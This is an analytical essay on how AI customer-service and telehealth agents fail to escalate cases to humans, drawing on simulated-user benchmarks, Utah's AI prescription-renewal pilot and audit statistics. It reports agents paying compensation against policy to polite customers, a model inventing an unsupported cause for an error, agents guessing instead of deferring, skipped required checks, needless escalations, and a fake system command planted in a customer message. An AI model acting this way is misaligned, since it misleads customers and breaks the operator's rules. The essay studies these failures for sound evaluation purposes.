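Customers often react to a bad answer, which gives a customer-service model evidence that a prescription form lacks. Sandbank and colleagues at IBM used those reactions in *Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017), an early attempt to find chats that needed a human. Their detector checked whether customers rephrased a question, became emotional or asked for a person, and whether the bot repeated itself or failed to understand. In logs from two commercial systems, using these signs raised the detector's F1 score by around 20% compared with using only the words of the conversation. F1 combines the share of bad conversations found with the share of alarms that are correct.

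Modern chatbots rarely admit that they don't understand, so one of those signs has probably become less useful. The others are still used, for example in Twilio's sample instructions and Taobao's monitoring software, and would have flagged Daniel's case once he had received the same explanation twice.

An alarm triggered by a customer's anger may come too late, though, as the Taobao experiment found. Reacting to the first repeated question would give human agents a better chance to help, but it would also cause more false alarms from people who only want a clearer explanation. And a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain. If the assistant had told Daniel that the $89 was a standard closing fee, he might have thanked it and paid, and a detector would have had no sign of a problem.

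## Tests with simulated users who withhold details or demand a human

Whether a model notices an unusual case depends partly on who describes it. Researchers can measure this by giving several simulated users the same problem, with the same correct outcome, and changing only how they behave. For example, one patient might volunteer a full history while another says very little. If the model does worse with the second patient, the difficulty of the case can't be the reason.

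### The same case with a different user

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models this way in six fields, including health and customer service. Each simulated user follows a personality description that the tested model never sees. In health and customer service, every version of a conversation starts with the same opening message and first reply, so the versions diverge only when the user answers that reply. A neutral user with no assigned personality provides the comparison. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna played most of the users and did most of the grading.

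Simulated users are too easy to deal with, which is the main weakness of this method. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that 29% of real people's messages in customer-service tests were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's when it played the customer. AI agents succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered all their information at the start and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes.

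Telling a simulated user to be terse or difficult should narrow that gap, but it still follows a script. Trying several simulators is only a partial check, because they could all share unrealistic habits. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), an agent's scores hardly changed when different language models played the user, but this doesn't rule out shared habits. Simulated patients were also a poor guide to real ones in Bean and colleagues' experiment. The differences between types of user are therefore more trustworthy than the success rates.

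### Patients who volunteer little

For the health tests, Deng and colleagues prepared 200 medical cases. On average, each had 27 facts that the patient could reveal and 13 items that a doctor should ask about or act on. The tested model played the doctor, and the simulated patient (or, in 25 cases, a carer) followed one of five profiles or was simply cooperative.

| Simulated patient | Facts revealed | Items covered (inquiry score) |
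|---|---|---|
| Informed, forthcoming, trusting | 67.55% | 58.05% |
| Informed, forthcoming, sceptical | 67.86% | 57.89% |
| Neutral | 63.67% | 55.85% |
| Novice who is patient and open but volunteers little | 52.81% | 51.87% |
| Novice who is private and hurried, trusting | 51.66% | 51.03% |
| Novice who is private and hurried, sceptical | 52.29% | 51.24% |

On the same cases, the share of facts that models gathered was 15.93 percentage points lower with the trusting but private and hurried novice than with the trusting, informed patient (95% confidence interval 15.05 to 16.78), or about four fewer facts per case. Their inquiry scores were 7.08 points lower (6.37 to 7.80), or about one inquiry item per case. All 20 models did worse with the novice. Part of the drop in inquiry scores comes directly from the patient's silence, because models get credit for some items when the patient volunteers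 the information.

One case shows how a problem can look routine when the user leaves out details. A 30-year-old has had back pain since moving a heavy object. The novice mainly described pain, stiffness and the response to treatment, and Claude Opus 5.5 suggested a muscle or ligament strain. The same model discussed possible joint injury and inflammation with the informed patient, who also reported examination findings, blood tests and an MRI scan.

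Privacy and impatience seem to explain little of the gap. The open, unhurried novice revealed only about one percentage point more than the private, hurried one. Patients who know some medicine and volunteer details differ much more from those who do neither. In terms of the flag-sensitivity formula, this is more a failure of recognition than of reporting.

The test probably understates the effect of privacy. The trusting, private novice displayed only 34% of its assigned traits when it had an opportunity, compared with 81% for the trusting, informed patient. The instructions also required even reluctant patients to answer a direct question if they knew the answer, which a real patient who wants to leave the pharmacy with a prescription does not have to do.

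### Giving patients what they ask for

A model can satisfy a patient and still miss most of their medical history. Deng and colleagues separately scored whether each model met the needs patients expressed, such as plain language or a quick answer.

| Model | Expressed needs met | Items covered | Facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 98.54% | 41.00% | 36.99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.73% | 59.00% | 64.37% |
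| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.62% | 59.87% | 65.60% |
| MiniMax M3 | 80.07% | 62.28% | 70.58% |

In one eye case, the private, hurried patient told GPT-6 Sol that they wanted to focus on what to do next. The model gave them next steps, and the conversation ended with 27% of the facts revealed. The informed patient mentioned uncorrected long-sightedness and later supplied measurements, which brought the share to 77%. The judge gave the model full marks for meeting expressed needs in both conversations. A service that relied on satisfaction ratings to find missed cases would probably have overlooked the first one.

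GPT-6 Astra did both reasonably well. Asking more questions doesn't seem to require a stronger model. MiniMax M3 and Muse Glimmer 30B had the two lowest average task scores across five fields but drew out more facts from patients than any other model. Developers may therefore be able to improve questioning considerably through instructions or training.

These are among the most recent results on follow-up questions, and they agree with those from CARE-Bench. Even with the neutral, cooperative patient, over a third of the facts never came up in the conversations. Some of those facts would have made no difference to the patient's care, and the scores don't measure whether the model reached the right diagnosis or would have called a physician. No clinician checked the conversations.

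### Customers who keep asking and customers who give up

In the customer-service tests, each model received a written policy, a set of tools and 132 cases. The policy required the model to approve some requests, refuse others and pass some to a manager. Eight types of customer and a neutral one brought the same cases. Deng and colleagues analysed the conversations of 14 models in detail.

The largest increase in needless hand-offs came from a customer who wanted to know the reason for a decision, even a favourable one. In 41 cases that should be approved and closed under the policy, 31.2% of this customer's conversations ended in a hand-off to a manager (179 of 574), compared with 3.8% for the neutral customer. Of the 179 hand-offs, 152 counted as wrong endings under the scoring rules.

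In one of these cases, a company had removed a free-returns service from a customer's plan by mistake. All 20 models restored it. The customer then asked what had caused the mistake, but the cause wasn't in the company's records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 said it couldn't see the cause and offered to escalate the question to a manager, and the customer accepted. Seventeen of the 20 models ended the case with a hand-off.

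The scoring may be too harsh here, since a manager might have found the cause and saying "I can't see why" was honest. One of the three models that closed the case, Gemini 3.8 Flash, told the customer that the error had happened during an update, which nothing in the records supported. A company that penalises every unnecessary hand-off could encourage answers like that. But the other two models closed the case without inventing anything, by saying it had been an error and no rule was involved.

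A customer who gave up early caused the opposite problem. In 34 cases, the policy required the model to refuse the request, take a callback number, and then pass the request to a manager. This customer said "never mind" as soon as the model refused. Completion fell from 71.6% to 47.7%, and the share of conversations that failed only because of how they ended rose from 0.7% to 25.0%.

Across all the cases, the models' decisions to approve, refuse or escalate hardly changed with the type of customer. They were wrong in 8.3% of conversations with the neutral customer and in 7.7% to 11.5% with the others. The customer's persistence had a much larger effect on who reached a manager. Some customers reached one by asking another question after the AI had already solved their problem, and some who were entitled to a manager left without reaching one.

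### Customers who doubt what they said

Another type of customer stated a fact, began to doubt it, and wanted the model to check it against the account or order. Models met that need only 37.1% of the time on average, the lowest rate for any type.

The models did much better when the policy already required the check. In 12 cases, the customer misremembered a detail in the record, and the policy required the model to look it up. Models met the need in 108 of these 126 scored conversations (85.7%). In the other 120 cases, they did so in 208 of 809 conversations (25.7%), because they usually accepted the customer's self-correction and moved on.

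The judge couldn't see which records the models had opened, so some may have checked without saying so. The customer's doubts didn't lower task completion, which was 73.2% compared with 72.5% for the neutral customer, so the unchecked corrections were mostly harmless in these cases. They would matter more in a service where the customer's second version of events was wrong and determined whether a human saw the case.

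### Insistence and tone

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) used more forceful simulated customers. An AI model read a fictional company's documents and built a support agent, which then handled the customers' tickets. The test had 668 tickets and 15,571 conversations. Software checked whether each ticket ended with the right priority, team, payments and other actions, so the pass rates didn't depend on an AI judge.

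The simulated customers had 14 behaviours. The plain customer was clear and cooperative, while others answered only what support asked, opened vaguely, asked to skip a step, demanded a person, or typed in a hurry. The plain customer's tickets passed 66% of the time, and each of the other 13 behaviours had a lower pass rate. Customers who got a detail wrong and corrected it in their next message had the lowest rate, less than half the plain customer's. The next lowest rates were for customers who kept asking for a person and those whose tone didn't match the seriousness of the problem.

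Devanathan and colleagues attribute the entire drop to agents gathering less information from difficult customers. That goes too far because, as they acknowledge, each ticket had only one behaviour. An even split would give each behaviour about 43 tickets, and some sets may have been harder than others. All the support agents and customers also ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the many conversations are much stronger evidence about that model than about AI agents in general.

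Repeated demands for a person led agents to make hand-offs that the company's policy prohibited. The test counts these as failures, but the customer might not. If the California bill became law, it could require a hand-off that fails this test. The result shows that insistence works on this model, but not that the people who insisted should have been refused.

The mistakes over tone are harder to defend. Customers with minor problems sounded alarmed, while those with serious ones said there was no rush. Agents let tone change a ticket's priority, although the company's rules based priority on the facts. The published results combine alarmed and relaxed customers, so they don't show which led to more errors. Customers who sound relaxed about a serious problem, as Ruth would have, are the more worrying case for escalation, for much the same reason as relatives who play symptoms down.

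### Polite requests for money

Devanathan and colleagues report that roughly nine in ten agents paid when customers asked for payments they weren't entitled to. On the two tickets they describe in detail, 61 of 72 agents (85%) paid.

On one ticket, an airline had cancelled a flight with five days' notice, and the customer asked the agent to skip the usual steps and process compensation. The airline compensated passengers for cancellations only if they had less than 72 hours' notice. Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts, always in their first reply. The agent's files contained the 72-hour rule in 31 of the attempts, and agents paid in 23 of those. On the other ticket, a man asked for a family exception on his sister's booking, and agents refunded the money in 34 of 36 attempts.

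One customer's message included a fake system command to issue a $500 credit, and no agent issued it in 144 attempts. Developers have evidently trained models to resist such crude manipulation, but not to resist polite requests from ordinary customers.

It is unclear how much the politeness contributed, because the researchers didn't run the same tickets with a customer who simply asked whether compensation was due. Some agents might have paid anyway because they misread the rule or didn't check the dates. Either way, a customer would not have needed any special skill to exploit the service.

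The low pass rate for customers who corrected themselves has a similar cause. Two paired tickets began with the same sentence about a delayed flight. On the harder one, the customer first said that both passengers on the booking had flown and was meant to explain later that only one had. Agents failed this ticket in all 144 attempts. In the 141 conversations on record, they issued a credit 128 times, and in 123 of those the conversation ended before the customer could correct the number of passengers. A real customer could write back, but might not after receiving too much money.

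Agents also rarely deferred when no rule covered a request. The researchers deleted the rule that said which team should handle a certain kind of request, so the right response was to leave the team unchanged or hand the ticket to a person. Only 8 of 70 attempts passed. In 57, the agent sent the request to a team named elsewhere in the documents, often in its first reply. The model that built the agent had usually written this guess into the agent's instructions, so they didn't show that a rule was missing. The simulated customers were plain and cooperative and did nothing to prompt a handoff to a human.

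### Remedies the tests support

Making the agent check the conditions before it acts has the most direct support. All six correct responses to the cancelled-flight ticket came from two of the six agent designs, and Devanathan and colleagues link these refusals to step-by-step checklists. One of these agents calculated that the passenger had received 119 hours' notice and declined to pay. The numbers are small, but the explanation is convincing because an agent that has to compare 119 hours with 72 is harder to sway with a polite request.

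A check in the software itself is stronger still. In one build, the tool that disables a customer's access key works only if the person asking is listed as an administrator or security contact, however much they insist. Similarly, a service's software could hand a case to a human whenever a patient reports a certain symptom, even if the patient sounds calm.

The researchers also recommend that agents confirm the details before any action that is hard to reverse. This would give customers time to correct themselves, but would require another message. It wouldn't help someone who confidently confirms a wrong answer, as Ruth would have done if asked to confirm that she had no side effects.

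Written procedures can make agents ask more before they act. For *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 complaint scenarios in which customers reveal their experience gradually. Agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and did substantially better when they had all the customer's information from the start. Giving four models a written procedure raised their average scores for complaint handling by 0.40 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale. Adding sample cases to the procedure removed most of that gain.

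For quiet patients, Deng and colleagues suggest briefly explaining why a question matters and then asking a few targeted questions. They didn't test this, but the experiment with Fitbit users supports the general idea. A service could also make a few questions compulsory, so that a patient who asks to be quick gets a shorter conversation but is still asked about dizziness.

Customers who give up need a different solution. If the policy says a refused case should go to a manager, the service could register the hand-off when it sends the refusal, using the contact details on the account. The customer could then leave without losing the review. None of these tests tried this, but it would remove the step at which many of those conversations failed.

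Checks against account records also address a common failure in which agents trust reports they haven't verified. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), this often happened when users gave little information or left a wrong assumption uncorrected. *AppWorld-UL* describes agents that recognised a problem with a task but invented the missing information instead of asking for it. For self-doubting customers, the difference between 85.7% and 25.7% suggests that a compulsory check can help a lot, although the two groups of cases also differed in other ways.

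Instructing a model to check isn't always enough. Deng and colleagues found 3,564 conversations in which the model made the right decision but didn't follow the required steps. In about two-thirds of these, it never made a required look-up, and in another 27% it made the look-up only after deciding. Most of the skipped look-ups, such as a customer's membership level, wouldn't have changed the answer, so the models seem to have judged fairly well what they could leave out. A service that needs the check every time should still build it into the software.

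In the 12 cases where the customer misremembered something, the record was right. An agent that always believed the record would do well on those cases but fail customers like Daniel.

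## Records from deployed telehealth and customer service

A live service has to work out from its own records which cases it should have passed to a person, because it has no list of them as a test with invented cases does. Utah has published results from its prescription-renewal pilot with Doctronic. The invented example of Ruth's renewal followed the procedure planned for the pilot's last phase, in which most renewals go to the pharmacy without a physician reading them.

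Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah opened in January 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, it was still in its first phase seven months later, with physicians reviewing the AI's work.

### What the service checks and what it asks

The agreement between Doctronic and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out each step of a renewal.

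| What the service needs to know | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| Who the patient is | An outside identity-checking company |
| The drug and dose on the label | The patient's photograph of the label or bottle |
| Whether a newer prescription exists | Surescripts, a national pharmacy database |
| What the drug is for and whether it works | The patient |
| Side effects and symptoms | The patient |
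| Other medicines and supplements | Mostly the patient, though pharmacy data can show other prescriptions |
| New illnesses, allergies and recent laboratory tests | The patient |

The service therefore has good independent evidence of who the patient is and what a clinician prescribed, but it relies almost entirely on the patient to report how the treatment is going. Even the pharmacy data show only that a patient collected the pills, not whether they took them.

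The software doesn't send patients to a physician if it can't confirm their identity or read the label during the first checks. Instead, it shows a message that it can't help and gives them an email address for technical support.

After receiving the patient's answers, the software escalates cases that are too complex, contain conflicting information or suggest a complication. Each renewal is labeled as coming from an AI, and pharmacists can send it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong. A pharmacist who knows the patient may notice something the patient never typed. Doctronic also has a language model review every conversation for errors, but that model reads the same answers as the first one.

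In Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), a reporter describes asking an AI service to renew a drug that would normally have been eligible. The service refused and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor. The reporter then turned down the prescription because they had refilled it recently. The reason for the refusal isn't clear, but pharmacy data can show a recent refill even if the patient doesn't report it.

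In Utah's second renewal pilot, Legion Health's software must escalate any case involving suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy or a request for a human, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. A fixed list leaves less to the model's judgment, but the software still has to detect these conditions from what patients tell it. For example, someone in a manic episode may feel wonderful and report that the medicine is working.

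### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months of the Doctronic pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians who reviewed both groups agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and called the other 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, the results were roughly as follows.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
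|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6, where the physician wanted more information |
| Escalate (28) | 19 | 9, where the physician saw no need for escalation |

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. The reported percentages come without a number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The 95% confidence interval around the 91% would be about 84% to 96% if the physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, and about 89% to 93% if they had reviewed 1,000.

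When a reviewer wanted more information before renewing, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of the renewals, at least one of the two thought the AI's recommendation was appropriate. This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a second opinion could only turn disagreement into agreement. The renewals that the first physician approved do not seem to have had a second review. If second reviewers had objected to 5% of those, both physicians would have supported about 86% of the AI's renewals.

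The second physicians may well have been right to overrule the first. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is decent evidence that the AI interprets patients' answers much as physicians do, but two physicians who read the same incomplete answers can easily agree on the wrong decision.

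According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI's reasons for escalating included complications and the need for new lab work. The results don't separate these cases from those in which the patient asked for a physician. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure patients' requests only from the second phase, so the early results don't show how often patients flag their own cases.

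Other early evidence is mildly encouraging. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but state officials thought these were unlikely to harm typical users.

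The state has since started an independent review, but its results do not seem to be public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in the year. Before the pilot, the company's main evidence was its own study of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in about 80% of cases. That study tested urgent care diagnosis and did not cover prescription renewals.

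### Agreement about an incomplete interview

In the state's results, a renewal counts as appropriate if the physician agreed with it, in Fierce Healthcare's words, "based on the information the AI had gathered". A case like Ruth's would therefore raise the agreement rate.

The same would happen with every patient who left out a decisive fact and gave no sign of it. If 10% of patients had done this, physicians could still have agreed with 91% of the renewals. A physician can phone the patient or ask for outside evidence, and some of these reviewers wanted confirmation such as laboratory results. But the published figures don't show how often anyone obtained it or what it revealed.

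Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, using cases in which physicians called the AI overly cautious. Those physicians worked from the AI's interview. If the AI escalates a patient because of a vague remark about feeling tired, and the reviewer sees nothing else of concern, the company might teach the AI to approve such cases, even though a phone call would have revealed a serious side effect in some of them.

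State officials called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, TechTarget reports, although they would eventually like to see less of it. Their position seems right while nobody knows how many cases are missed. Needless escalations annoy patients and physicians, so the company will feel more pressure to reduce them than to look for missed cases.

### The dispute over health records

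In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter, the board argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that when he sees people after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed.

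Officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. The physician review is a good reason to think the first phase was no more dangerous than an ordinary online renewal. It doesn't show whether the later phases will be safe, and the board's letter was mainly about an AI that renews prescriptions on its own.

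Automatic renewals may also remove other chances to notice a problem. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on other health problems. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) adds that a patient's usual prescriber wouldn't know about a Doctronic renewal without looking for it. Ruth's doctor might therefore assume she had stopped taking lisinopril, or not think about it at all.

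In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three ways to give the AI more information:

- Option A would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment on the first or second visit.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these and to record the patient's reason for declining.
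- Option C would change nothing.

The office chose Option B, mostly to protect access for people without a regular doctor. By one estimate, they make up 22.1% of Utah adults, and national estimates range from 9.7% to about 25%. Option A's requirement wouldn't exclude them outright, because they could take the free appointment, but some would decline the appointment or give up.

The officials also compared the AI with how renewals already work. Pharmacists in Utah can give a patient an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests, spending little time on each. This is a fair reply to the medical board, whose letter describes a careful reassessment that many patients don't get. But the memorandum concedes that the comparison is "not a complete defense", because a pharmacist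 or emergency doctor can talk to the patient face to face. It also concedes that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for.

The weakest part of the case for Option B is the claim that the list of eligible drugs already excludes those for which a health record would matter most. The agreement's list includes metformin, lisinopril (a blood-pressure drug) and levothyroxine (a thyroid hormone). But the memorandum says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and some blood-pressure drugs, and it includes thyroid tests among the useful information in a record. It also proposes requiring recent laboratory results for three drugs that reduce clotting and for chlorthalidone, a diuretic. If those drugs need recent results, the original list did not exclude all the drugs for which a record matters.

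Option B might still be the best of the three, because running out of medicine is also dangerous. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But the patients who accept the recommendation may not be the ones who need it most. Someone who is hiding a side effect to avoid a physician has a reason to decline both a records check and an appointment, and can say it is for privacy.

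An appointment would probably help someone like Ruth more than a record would. Her dizziness began just a month before the renewal, so her record would show low blood pressure only if somebody had measured it since then. A clinician on a video call could ask whether she feels dizzy when she stands up.

The state later told the medical board that it had improved the requirements on health records, clarified the process for certain drugs and removed one drug from the list. The memorandum had recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

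### The American College of Physicians' objections

In a June letter to the medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, opposed any move to automatic renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It mainly objects that agreement between the AI and physicians doesn't establish safety by itself. It wants an evaluation that also checks whether the AI misses clinically significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses refills, or works less well for historically underserved patients.

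The college also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If reviewers know that the AI has recommended a renewal, some of their agreement may come from deference. The state could test this by giving some reviewers the patient's answers without the AI's decision. If they approved noticeably fewer renewals, the 91% would partly result from how Doctronic presents the cases.

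Utah does not seem to have published a direct reply to the college, but state officials and supporters of AI prescribing have answered similar criticism. In its reply to the medical board, the state emphasises that each phase must prove safe before the next begins. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Doctronic had been overly cautious, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license medical AI, attributes the opposition mainly to economic fears among doctors and other health workers.

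None of these replies answers the main objection. Doctors may have a financial interest in keeping renewals, but that doesn't make the agreement rate a better measure of missed cases. An AI that escalates too many harmless cases can still approve patients like Ruth, because it can respond only to what patients tell it. The phases would answer the college only if the tests between them checked for facts that patients leave out.

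The state's best argument is that automatic renewals could be as safe as the system they replace, and much quicker, if clinicians who approve refills from a queue miss just as many problems. Testing that would require the same audit of both systems, and neither side cites one.

### Estimating missed cases with an audit

An audit of cases that the AI did not escalate can estimate how many it missed, but a small audit that finds nothing proves less than it seems to. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of finding no misses in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a useful approximation called the rule of three:

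*highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases checked*

With no misses in the 250 audited cases, the upper limit on the miss rate is 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. If the rate were any higher, the audit would have found at least one miss more than 95% of the time. A service that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year could therefore miss up to about 1,200 cases annually and still pass that audit.

The agreement sets these quotas for physicians' reviews:

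| Phase | Cases reviewed | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | All decisions for the first 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | All decisions for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| Three | 5 to 10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

Some news reports differ from the agreement. Axios, citing Politico, reports that physicians must review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while Fierce Healthcare says that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same figures as the agreement for the first two phases. The agreement is the best authority unless the state has amended it. The sampling rate matters because reviewing all of the next 1,000 patients and finding no misses would lower the upper limit on the miss rate to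 0.3%, while checking only 100 of them would leave it at 3%.

Even 250 patients would provide fewer than 250 useful cases, because the AI escalates some requests. If each patient made one request and the AI recommended renewal for 72%, physicians would check 180 renewals, and the limit would be about 1.7%. Some patients renew several prescriptions, but their renewals aren't fully separate cases, because a patient who leaves out a symptom once will probably leave it out again.

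The rule of three also assumes that the auditor would recognise every miss. If the auditor would recognise only some of them, the formula becomes:

*highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ (number of cases checked × share of misses that the auditor can find)*

If reading the interview revealed one in five missed cases, finding none in 180 renewals would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 8%. If every missed case were like Ruth's, reading interviews would find none of them, so no number of reviews could put an upper limit on the miss rate.

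In a better audit, a nurse would phone randomly chosen patients whose cases the AI didn't escalate, ask about specific symptoms, and have them take their blood pressure where relevant. At the pilot's rates, the AI would renew 720 of every 1,000 requests and correctly escalate about 193. Suppose the nurse checks 100 of the 720 renewals and finds 4 patients who should have seen a physician. That suggests the AI missed about 29 unusual cases among the 720, so it would have caught 193 of 222, or 87%.

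With 4 misses in 100 checks, there could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 71 misses among the 720, so the system could have caught between 73% and 96% of unusual cases. Checking 500 would narrow that range considerably. To calculate flag sensitivity, the service would also have to record which of the 193 escalations came from something the patient said and which from pharmacy data.

The monthly reviews in the third phase could provide enough cases. A service with 2,000 renewals a month would review at least 100, or 1,200 a year. If 1% of renewals were missed cases, a month's reviews would have a 63% chance of including at least one. But the agreement doesn't require reviewers to contact patients.

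Option B could provide another check with little extra work. When patients agree to share their records, Doctronic could have the AI make its decision from the interview alone, then see whether the record would have changed it. This would show how often patients omit facts that are already in their records. The result wouldn't necessarily apply to patients who decline to share them, and the check would miss symptoms that no clinician has recorded.

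Following patients over time would catch some of those. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm it learns of, but patients like Ruth may not connect the harm with the renewal. Hospital and pharmacy records could show whether patients with automatic renewals later have more falls, emergency visits or sudden dose changes than similar patients whose doctors renewed their prescriptions.

### An AI interview before a doctor's appointment

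A 2026 clinic study of AMIE, Google's experimental AI for medical conversations, used a better method to find what an interview missed. Patients described their symptoms to AMIE by text before an urgent-care appointment, then saw a clinician who could ask more questions and examine them. The researchers later took the final diagnosis from the patients' charts. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis in about 90% of cases.

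Supervisors watched the conversations live and did not have to stop any of them for safety reasons. With 98 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the share of conversations that would need stopping. The supervisors could respond to something a patient wrote, such as a plan for suicide, but not to something the patient left out. The appointment with the clinician protected against omissions, and an automatic renewal service removes that appointment for most patients.

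### What customer-service companies count

Companies that use chatbots usually publish how many conversations the AI handled and how much time it saved. The payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Klarna said customers resolved their issues in less than 2 minutes, compared with 11 minutes before, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%.

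The fall in repeat enquiries is the most useful of these figures, because customers whose problems remain will often come back. But customers who believe a wrong answer or give up won't. Repeat enquiries can also fall because a company has made itself harder to contact, although nothing suggests that this happened at Klarna.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that its service quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, while continuing to use AI. The admission is frank, given his strong interest in the technology's success, but it doesn't show which problems the AI had handled badly or how many of them it had recorded as resolved.

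Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were actually increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and having team leaders answer the phone. In August, the bank apologised, acknowledged that it still needed the jobs, and let the affected staff keep them.

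That case shows that a company can badly misjudge the human work that remains after it automates routine requests. It is weaker evidence that the bot gave wrong answers. Calls could have increased because the bot failed customers, or because more customers had problems it was never meant to solve. The bank could distinguish these explanations only by comparing the calls with what the same customers had earlier asked the bot.

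Neither Klarna nor Commonwealth Bank seems to have published how many customers its AI should have transferred but didn't. A company could estimate this number the way Utah could, by checking a random sample of closed conversations against other evidence. For a billing complaint, the auditor would need to check phone logs and emails as well as the account, because the account can be wrong, as Daniel's was.

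## Interviews and surveys on underreporting and gaming

A company's records can show that a user left something out but not the reason, which interviewers can ask about. The most useful interviews so far are about the online forms that patients in England use to ask their general practice for help, a system similar to an AI gatekeeper. The patient describes a problem in writing, and someone at the practice decides whether it needs an appointment, a prescription or just a reply. Practices have had to keep these forms open throughout their working hours since October 2025. Patients submitted almost 6 million forms in July 2025, up from 3.4 million a year earlier.

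### Not knowing who will read the form

Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 practitioners and 21 patients with anxiety or depression in and around Bristol in 2023 for *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*. Many liked the online forms. One patient said that "writing it is easier than saying it", and practitioners found it useful to know a nervous patient's history before a call.

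But some patients were unsure whether a receptionist, a nurse or a GP (general practitioner) would read what they wrote, and wondered whether the replies came from an AI. According to the paper's summary, concerns about the reader led patients to give only limited information, but the detailed results mostly describe patients who would rather phone for this reason. Khan, Pitchforth and colleagues (2024), in *What helps patients access web-based services in primary care?*, found a similar reaction among 2,246 written comments from patients across England. Some were less likely to use the forms for "personal matters" because they didn't know who was reviewing them.

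Practitioners had trouble telling routine cases from urgent ones when patients wrote little. They feared they would underestimate the risk and make someone who needed help quickly wait.

Practice staff read most of these forms, which limits what the interviews show about AI services. A patient who worries about a receptionist's opinion might tell software more, although people in the Würzburg experiment wrote less for a chatbot than for a doctor. The uncertainty about the reader probably applies to AI services too, because users seldom know which sentences a human will see. The practitioners' problem also applies, but software can ask a question immediately, while a practice may take a day to reply to a form.

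Archer and colleagues recommend telling patients on the form who will have access to it and when to expect a reply. This seems worth doing even if it doesn't make anyone write more.

One woman in her seventies filled in a form to get an appointment, waited the four days it mentioned, and then realised she had never pressed the final button. She had recognised her need and described it, but the practice had no record of her attempt.

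### What 41 interviews can show

Interviews are a good way to establish that people do something and to learn the reasons they give. If 10% of patients exaggerate on forms and would admit it, a random sample of 21 patients has an 89% chance of including at least one of them.

Interviews are poor at showing how common a behaviour is. If exactly one of 21 randomly chosen patients described a behaviour, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 24%. The Bristol patients weren't a random sample. The researchers sought a varied group from those who answered an invitation, and people with strong views about online care may have been more likely to answer. The interviews also took place by phone or video, which could have put off people who find remote contact difficult.

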